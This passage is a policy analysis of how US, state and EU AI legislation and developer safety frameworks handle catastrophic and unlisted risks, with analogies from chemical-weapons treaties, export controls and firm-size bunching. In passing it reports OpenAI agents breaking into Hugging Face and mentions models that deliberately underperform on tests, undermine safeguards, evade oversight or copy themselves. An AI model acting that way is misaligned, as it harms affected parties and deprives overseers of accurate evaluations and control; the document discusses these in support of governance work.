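Even when a danger is listed and imminent, the developer can dispute how much the model contributed to it. If a terrorist group would have a 30 per cent chance of success without the model and 33 per cent with it, the developer could call the difference slight. If a hundred such groups tried, it would mean about three more successful attacks. A court that looked at one group at a time could find that the model did not materially contribute in any case.

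### The FRONTIER Act

The draft's main rival is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July with four other sponsors. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same minimum harm, exclusions and single-incident requirement as California's, but a slightly different list of risks. The list includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without human supervision. It also includes help with a "cyber weapon", so it covers hackers who direct a model themselves, unlike California's definition. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage.

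Another change in the FRONTIER Act may make two of its provisions conflict. California's law covers "expert-level" help with a weapon, while the Act covers help that is "not publicly available". If a rival has already released a model that gives anyone the same help, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available. But the exclusion for public information still doesn't count what other foundation models provide, so a court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

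The bill's duties depend on the size of the developer, with the financial tests measured over three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did |
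| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises, while the licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether those promises were good enough for the benefits of the developer's models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that this approach covers only a handful of companies and spares startups needless red tape. However, the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that had spent $10 billion of its investors' money but sold almost nothing would be in the lowest tier.

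The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise these thresholds by regulation as the largest training runs grew, but could not lower them to cover smaller models as training became more efficient.

### Who could halt a model, and how fast

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This applies to developers in every tier. After giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, the Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. If the danger is too close to allow time for that, the Secretary can issue the order first.

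The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but no court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge could hear its other objections.

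Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the halted model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, including a smaller model distilled from it.

AEGIS reverses the order, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. Anthropic's June framework allowed temporary remedies in imminent cases, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them. If the AEGIS draft includes something similar, the bills would differ much less.

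The bills also differ on some of the invented cases. The FRONTIER Act's list covers the chemical weapon and the thirty bank thefts, though the thefts would still have to count as one incident. The list does not include mass manipulation, but a model that defrauded people without supervision might qualify, because the bill treats theft by false pretence as theft.

It is harder to say whether a danger two years away counts as imminent. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which describes when the risk exists, not when people would die. A model that is helping terrorists today arguably presents a risk today, even if the attack is two years away. But on that reading almost every catastrophic risk would be imminent, and a judge might doubt that Congress added a word that has almost no effect.

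### The dispute over the floor

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, criticised Anthropic's draft. Anthony Cimino defended it, replying that the minimum-harm threshold comes from California law and that the draft leaves other government powers intact.

In September, Encode AI had already joined ARI (2026) and other groups in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Anthropic's draft would require independent evaluation, but developers would still write their own frameworks, and the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Reuters reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done,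 though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Cimino is right that the numbers come from California, but California uses them for a different purpose. If a model falls below the floor in SB 53, its developer has less to assess and publish, and nothing in the law stops an official from using some other power against the model. If a model falls below the floor in AEGIS, the Commerce Department can't ask a judge to halt it. A floor that is too high leaves the public with less information under SB 53, but could leave it without the chance to prevent a disaster under AEGIS. A legislature that accepted a threshold of 50 deaths for disclosure might well choose a different number, or none, for a temporary halt. The draft also lists fewer dangers than SB 53, and California's definition doesn't require imminence.

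The claim about other powers matters more, because a high floor would do much less harm if officials could use AEGIS for the worst cases and other laws for the rest. But according to Reuters, the draft explicitly prohibits any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

The government has recently used another power, export controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic said it cut off access to two of its models on 12 June because of these controls, and restored access on 1 July after the government lifted them. If AEGIS had been in force, its reported wording would seem to have forbidden any department other than Commerce from suspending a model in this way. Commerce itself could have acted only through a judge, at least if its reason was catastrophic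 risk.

Under the draft, prosecutors could presumably still charge people who commit crimes with a model, but prosecutions mostly come after the harm. The draft would be easier to defend if its prohibition applied only to officials who act because of catastrophic risk, leaving them free to act on other grounds. The press accounts mention no such limit, but the FRONTIER Act has one. Its emergency power is the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official with a separate legal power could still use it against a model that threatened 40 people, because the restriction doesn't cover dangers below the floor.

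Under the reported version of AEGIS, nobody in the federal government could suspend that model, because the danger would be too small for Commerce to act and the prohibition would bar everyone else. The floor and the prohibition together are therefore a much stronger objection to the draft than the floor alone. Anthropic could answer most of this objection by limiting the prohibition to dangers that Commerce has the power to act on.

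There is a case for some restriction, because without one an administration that failed to convince a judge could get the same result by calling the danger something else. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this after June. But this concern supports requiring other agencies to follow a fair procedure too, and it doesn't explain why none of them should be able to act on a danger to 40 people.

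Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI developers have recently disclosed, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, caused neither $1 billion in damage nor widespread deaths. This doesn't prove that the minimum harm is set too high, because the test concerns what a model might do, and a small incident could be good evidence of a large risk. Still, an official would have to use a break-in that hurt nobody to argue that a model might cause a disaster that kills more than 50 people, and would have to do it quickly enough to matter.

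### Congress since October

A third proposal comes from the Senate, where Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models and require developers to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They were also considering limits on state laws and a role for federal courts in blocking releases. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". By late September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

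One planned bill sets no minimum level of harm. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" permanently. They define it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate people. Applying the ban would require deciding when a model matches human performance rather than predicting casualties, so it would face the same difficulties as other capability thresholds.

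Congress has passed none of these bills. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as waiting in a House committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new majorities may be less willing to override state laws, since Business Today reported that Democrats had largely resisted weakening the safeguards in California, Illinois and New York. Both AEGIS and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the targets of the House bill's provision.

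Cruz told reporters that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. President Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, and in December he was still resisting anything that might slow the industry, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

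## Open-ended clauses and their forms

A rule can cover a danger missing from its list only through an open-ended clause. These clauses take four main forms. A general duty requires the developer to meet a broad standard, such as not creating an unreasonable risk. A residual risk category extends a list to other risks that share some stated feature with the listed ones. A power to designate lets an official decide that a rule applies to a particular model. Finally, a developer may reserve discretion by stating that it can do more than its commitments require.

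| Form | Who may invoke it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | A regulator or prosecutor, and in some laws an injured person | The developer, from the day the law takes effect |
| Residual risk category | The developer first, then whoever supervises it | The developer, once somebody concludes that a risk belongs in the category |
| Power to designate | Only the official who holds it | The developer of the designated model, from the date of the decision |
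| Reservation of discretion | Only the developer | Nobody |

The table describes how general duties, residual categories and designation powers work when they are backed by law. In a voluntary company policy, these clauses bind the company only as far as it chooses to follow them, unless a law like California's makes the policy enforceable.

### General duties in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a general duty with a list. The version the legislature passed barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The same ban applied to internal use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

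The bill listed three kinds of critical harm: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and casualties or damage on the same scale from crimes committed by a model acting with limited human oversight. A final item covered other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

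The bill was therefore open-ended about both the kind of harm and its likelihood. In the earlier example, a model persuades millions of people to refuse a vaccine, and thousands die as a result. California's Attorney General could have argued that the deaths were comparable in severity to a chemical attack, although manipulation was not on the list. The developer could have replied that the risk was not unreasonable, because the deaths were unlikely or it had taken sensible precautions.

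American courts have a rough method for deciding what is unreasonable, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million, so a safeguard that halves the risk saves $5 million on average, and a developer that refuses to spend $4 million on it is acting unreasonably. But if the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the safeguard saves only $500,000 and isn't worth the money. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of an AI disaster to within a factor of ten, so two honest experts could apply the same method and disagree about whether the developer broke the law.

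SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care in building safeguards. It told courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models. Training compute could also be evidence under a general duty like this, without settling the result. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, suggests that courts could treat a model's compute as an indicator of whether its developer should have foreseen the harm.

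In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He was objecting to the list of sizes and costs that determined which models the bill covered, and his stated reasons had little to do with the word "unreasonable". Many developers and investors had also objected to the liability, but the veto message is weak evidence that the general duty was the reason the bill failed.

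New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was open-ended about how likely the harm had to be, but it covered only certain kinds of harm. The harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The bill had no item for harms of comparable severity, so the vaccine case would have fallen outside the ban however likely the deaths were.

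Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. The amendments replaced the ban with duties close to those in California's SB 53, mainly to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents. Technology companies had lobbied against the original text, and Hochul presented the amended version as a common benchmark for the two states. Nobody ever applied either state's ban to a model, so their history is better evidence about the politics of a general duty than about how well one would work.

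### A duty to look for further risks

The EU has kept an open-ended duty in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" but doesn't list those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives providers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

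Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others, starting by compiling possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider incidents, what they know about their own and similar models, and any relevant information from the Commission's AI Office or the scientific panel.

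The provider then checks whether each risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the European market, and could spread at scale. It also considers, for example, how fast the harm would develop and whether anyone could reverse it. A risk that qualifies as systemic gets the same basic treatment as the four named risks, and the provider may go ahead with the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable.

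A model that can run a hundred thousand tailored scams at once would pass a rule whose closed list covers only biology and hacking. Under the Code, its provider would have to consider the effect on public security and society, and would find it hard to deny that the harm could spread at scale. The provider might argue that fraud doesn't depend on the most advanced capabilities, since older models can write convincing letters. The AI Office could dispute this argument, and the provider would at least have had to put its reasoning in writing.

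However, the duty is to search, and a provider can search honestly and find nothing. The article on compute thresholds gives a reason to expect such failures. When OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps are an artefact of tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. Even if they are right, this offers little reassurance to a regulator concerned with whether attacks succeed, because the first successful attack will still seem sudden to its victims.

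The search can also be narrow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies its risk assessment to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The search might therefore miss other unforeseen dangers in an internal model, at least under that document.

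The research categories in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework also serve as a residual category. OpenAI promises to develop tests for these abilities and publish summaries where feasible. Some of the categories affect how OpenAI treats listed dangers. If a model can deliberately do badly on tests, OpenAI will try to overcome this or assume the upper end of what the model might be able to do. If a model can undermine safeguards and has also reached a High or Critical level, the case for its safeguards must account for that ability.

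The planned response to a model that can survive and copy itself without help is to move that ability to the tracked list. This is a sensible long-term plan, but changing the list takes time, and the model may already exist. A residual category protects people from a new danger only if it allows someone to act before the list changes.

### The European power to designate

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission judges this by the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, its input and output types, its benchmark performance, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

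Annex XIII also covers a model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, and the Commission can also consider the number of other registered users. The distilled student model in the earlier example used less than half the compute needed to trigger the Act's compute-based presumption. If it performed almost as well as its teacher and thousands of companies adopted it, the Commission would still have good grounds to designate it.

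A provider's rights depend on how its model came under the rule. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can contest the classification as soon as it notifies the Commission. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment starting six months after the decision, if it offers objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

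Six months is a long time in this industry, so a mistaken designation could burden a small provider with a lot of evaluations and paperwork, but the provider can keep selling the model in the meantime. A power to halt a model would need a much faster appeal.

Designation depends on someone noticing the model, so a model that only its developer uses may never be designated. If a model is designated, its provider still has no extra duties for the period before the decision. Under a general duty, however, a regulator could later ask why the developer had ignored a danger it should have recognised at the time.

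### Discretion that a developer reserves for itself

Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company will delay a model based on what its competitors are doing. Before the list of scenarios, Anthropic states that these commitments leave it free to be cautious in other situations, for instance by not training or releasing a model. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

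The statement added nothing to the company's legal powers, since no law required it to sell a model just because its policy permitted the sale. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it had always been free to pause under version 3 and had only made this clearer in version 3.1, after readers pointed out unclear language. The statement also doesn't give employees, customers or regulators any right to demand a pause.

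The reservation may still be useful inside a company. Without it, an executive who wanted to release a worrying model could argue that the policy listed every reason for delay and that none applied. The reservation removes that argument, though the executive can still argue that the danger doesn't justify a delay.

Anthropic has gone beyond its thresholds in practice. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised a few months earlier to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company also used its discretion, pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time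 to meet its own safety standards.

According to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics by pointing to costly choices such as delaying the Mythos model. These choices probably were expensive, so reserved discretion has some value. But outsiders can't rely on a company to make the same choice next time, particularly if its finances get worse.

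A developer also has to suspect a danger before it can exercise discretion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it had underestimated what the model could do. Because this case-by-case judgement had failed, OpenAI replaced it with a listed trigger. Monitoring became mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as one called Sol, and this monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra compute.

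Companies can keep voluntary promises separate from legally enforceable documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, to separate compliance frameworks. This lets the company consider dangers that no statute names. However, California's Attorney General would presumably use the compliance framework to decide whether Anthropic had broken a legal promise. The same newsletter post relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

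### Duties that depend on competitors

An open-ended clause can also give a developer a way to do less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards for a listed danger if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
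- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on a shorter version of this provision, in which OpenAI said only that it "may adjust our requirements". The full conditions are much stricter than that version suggests. Having to tell the public could also deter OpenAI from using the provision casually.

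The weak point is the condition about overall risk. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 1 per cent chance of disaster in a year, and five careful developers' models create 0.1 per cent each, for a total of roughly 1.5 per cent. If one careful developer relaxes its safeguards and its share rises to 0.3 per cent, the total rises to 1.7 per cent. That developer might not consider the increase meaningful, and it is still much safer than the careless one. But if all five reason the same way, the total reaches 2.5 per cent, two-thirds higher than at the start.

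Competitors can also influence the result less conspicuously under the framework. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers factors including the "baseline risk from other deployments", which covers other companies' models and the safeguards they use. The three conditions don't clearly apply to this judgement. A competitor's careless release might therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without any formal adjustment or announcement.

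GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next safety level. Since version 3.0, firm commitments to delay apply only in certain competitive situations, and only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

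If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does. If a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay to do so.

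The scenarios leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are close to building a highly capable model, and one of those competitors has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither commitment to delay applies. This is the situation in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most and competitive pressure is most likely to cause an accident. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but couldn't automate AI research, would never trigger either commitment.

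OpenAI's safeguards thus apply by default and may loosen when a competitor is careless, while Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when it is ahead or its competitors are careful. Calvin describes version 3 as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic written in a personal capacity, answers this sort of criticism in advance by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a fair correction to anyone who thought the old promise was permanent. Still, having to revise a policy in public before breaking a promise is an obstacle, and a company doesn't face it when the promise never applied.

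Anthropic created a substitute for that obstacle. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. If it uses such an argument because risk across the industry is high, it must also explain in the report how competitors compare, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the reasoning easier to criticise, although everyone who approves the report is part of Anthropic's own governance.

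Laws that use the word "reasonable" can have the same weakness, since a court may judge a company partly by what its competitors do. SB 1047 included this comparison among its factors. But American courts have long refused to treat it as decisive. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios. He reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. A court following that principle would not excuse a frontier developer's poor safeguards just because everyone else's were poor.

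### A chemical ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has covered unlisted dangers for much longer than any rule on AI. Under its "general purpose criterion", a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The treaty defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on their life processes.

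A water company, for example, may store tonnes of chlorine because disinfecting a city's supply normally takes that much, but an army that puts the same chlorine into bombs has made chemical weapons. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, yet investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, have concluded that Syrian government forces attacked civilians with it in violation of the ban.

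The treaty's three lists, or schedules, name the chemicals that governments must declare and that OPCW inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 has the strictest limits because its chemicals, such as sarin, have few or no uses except as weapons. The Convention uses a separate, open-ended test to decide what is forbidden.

The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. Soviet scientists had developed them in secret, and the schedules negotiators completed in the early 1990s did not include them. In March 2018, someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and a woman who later came into contact with the poison died. The agent was on no schedule, but nobody could seriously claim that smearing a nerve agent on a man's door handle served a permitted purpose. Britain could therefore immediately call the attack a breach of the treaty.

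The treaty's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had expanded the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that was structurally similar to the newly listed ones but was not itself on the list, although the general ban covered both attacks.

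However, the ban did not help inspectors find the Novichok agents beforehand. Declarations and routine inspections concentrate on scheduled chemicals, so an unlisted agent could stay hidden until someone used it. Members can demand a special inspection of a suspicious site, but they have been very reluctant to do so. An open-ended ban makes it easier to condemn a new weapon, but inspectors still need a list, or something else that triggers inspections, to find one.

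Such a broad definition can also cover far too much. American prosecutors used the law that implements the treaty against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on a door, a car and a mailbox to hurt her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014, after Bond had spent years in prison, the Supreme Court overturned her conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover an ordinary local assault.

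The purpose test is hard to apply to AI models. Nerve agent has an obvious use, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer nearly always intends the harmless ones. A rule that banned only models intended for mass killing would cover almost none of those that worry regulators. The test makes more sense for users, since someone who asks a model for help with a weapon has a purpose. For developers, a rule would have to depend on what harm they should foresee, which raises the same difficulties as "unreasonable risk". The part about types and quantities might transfer better. A regulator could check whether the capabilities a developer offers, and the number of people who get them, fit its stated purpose. For example, a model for vaccine research that only forty vetted laboratories can use would fit.

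### How export controls reach unlisted goods

American export law combines a long list with two catch-alls. The Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technology in technical detail, and exporters need licences to send many of them to certain countries. Most everyday products are not on the list, so companies can usually export them freely.

One catch-all concerns the end use. For example, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the rules, listed or not, if the exporter knows someone will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. An exporter can send an ordinary industrial pump to a paint factory without a licence, but needs one for the same pump if the exporter knows the buyer is producing nerve agent. The government introduced broad controls of this kind in the early 1990s, when officials worried about how much unlisted equipment weapons programmes such as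 Iraq's had bought.

The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if the exporter deliberately avoids finding out. The Commerce Department also publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who refuses to say what a product is for. An exporter who sees such signs has to investigate before shipping. The open-ended duty therefore depends on facts about a particular sale and doesn't require the exporter to predict every possible misuse of pumps.

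The other catch-all is the "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department can tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because there is an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use. The department may do this by letter or orally, but under the chemical and biological weapons rule it must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. A company can't plead ignorance after receiving a notice, and even without one it must comply with the end-use rules if it has the necessary knowledge.

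NVIDIA's regulatory filings show how quickly this works. In August 2022, the government told the company that it needed licences to send its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, because of the risk of military use. The department issued general rules on advanced chips about six weeks later. In April 2025, the government told NVIDIA that it also needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which the general rules had allowed. NVIDIA expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use as planned. A few months later, the government said it would grant licences.

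The power to issue "is informed" notices is in effect a power to designate. Officials can use a notice to restrict a new product long before they could rewrite a list, and the company learns exactly what it may not do. But a notice to one company doesn't bind a competitor that sells something similar, and the department doesn't have to publish it, so outsiders may not know why officials acted or whether they treated companies equally. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Export controls led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models in June 2026, so these limits on review now matter to model developers as well as chip makers.

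### The vagueness objection

Critics say that companies can't tell in advance what open-ended clauses require, that officials can use them to punish companies they dislike, and that the uncertainty discourages investment. Meta made part of this argument in July 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainties for developers and measures it thought went beyond the AI Act.

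In the United States, a law that fails to give fair notice can be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court struck down a catch-all for this reason in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Federal law imposed much longer sentences on people caught illegally possessing guns if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The statute named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing a crime and guess whether it was risky enough. After years of contradictory decisions, the Court abandoned its attempts to interpret the clause.

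A release rule need not have the same defect. The Court objected largely because judges were assessing the risk of an imaginary crime, and it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A regulator deciding whether to halt a model could examine its test results, safeguards and intended users. The Court has also tolerated more vagueness in economic regulations than in criminal laws, partly because businesses can take legal advice and ask the regulator for clarification. A drafter who wants an open-ended clause to survive should therefore attach civil penalties to it and reserve prison for people who disobey a specific order.

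General duties are also used outside AI. American employers must follow thousands of specific safety rules and also keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. After a killer whale drowned a trainer in 2010, regulators used this general duty against the marine park SeaWorld, since no specific rule covered working in the water with whales. SeaWorld argued that it had not had fair notice, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2014 because the company's own records of earlier incidents showed that it knew the whales were dangerous.

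This answer works best for dangers that a developer has already seen. A company whose own testers had warned it about mass fraud could hardly claim to be surprised. The answer is much less persuasive for a danger that nobody had recognised, and the word "recognized" would probably protect the developer. So a general duty can be fair to developers and still fail to cover the least foreseeable dangers. A drafter could instead let an official designate a model or order a temporary halt, without punishing the developer for anything it did before the order. The developer then has notice of its duty even if nobody could have predicted the danger.

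Arbitrary use is a bigger worry with designation, because one official can select one company. Clear wording helps only a little, since officials can enforce even a precise rule selectively. Stronger safeguards are written reasons, a decision based on published criteria, a chance for the developer to respond, a fixed end date for the order and access to quick court review. The AI Act's designation power has most of these safeguards, but the letters to NVIDIA had few. They are most needed in an emergency, when an official may reasonably have to act first and explain later.

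The effect on investment depends on how profitable a model would be. Suppose a developer must spend $70 million on training and expects to earn $200 million if it can release the model. The project is worthwhile unless the chance of a ban exceeds 65 per cent. If expected earnings are only $80 million, the project stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 12.5 per cent. Vague clauses are therefore likely to discourage small companies and marginal projects more than the leading developers. A size threshold can exempt many of these companies, though it would also exempt a dangerous small model.

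Regulators could reduce the remaining uncertainty by giving developers an early opinion, much as exporters can ask the Commerce Department how the rules apply to a planned sale. A developer might submit its safety plan before a large training run and learn whether the regulator considered it adequate. The regulator could not promise to allow the release, because it would have to be free to change its mind if tests of the finished model revealed something new. Investors would still face some risk, mainly that the model turns out to be dangerous, but they arguably ought to bear that risk.

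## How thresholds are gamed

A developer that knows exactly where a duty begins can arrange to stay just outside it. This is profitable when crossing the threshold brings a sudden cost. Suppose each extra 10^24 FLOP of training adds $1 million to a model's profits, and any developer that passes 10^25 must spend $5 million on tests and paperwork. A developer that had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 would earn an extra $2 million by passing the threshold but spend $5 million to comply, so it does better to stop at 10^25. Crossing becomes worthwhile only above 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator would then see a cluster of models just below 10^25 and a gap just above it, a pattern that economists call bunching.

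The largest developers would mostly ignore a threshold like this, since they train far beyond it anyway. But if crossing it meant a ban, they would all have a reason to stop just short of it.

### French firms with 49 employees

Much of the evidence on bunching comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Among other duties, such a firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012, revised 2016) studied how firms responded, using tax records covering every French firm from 1995 to 2007. They concentrated on about 200,000 manufacturers.

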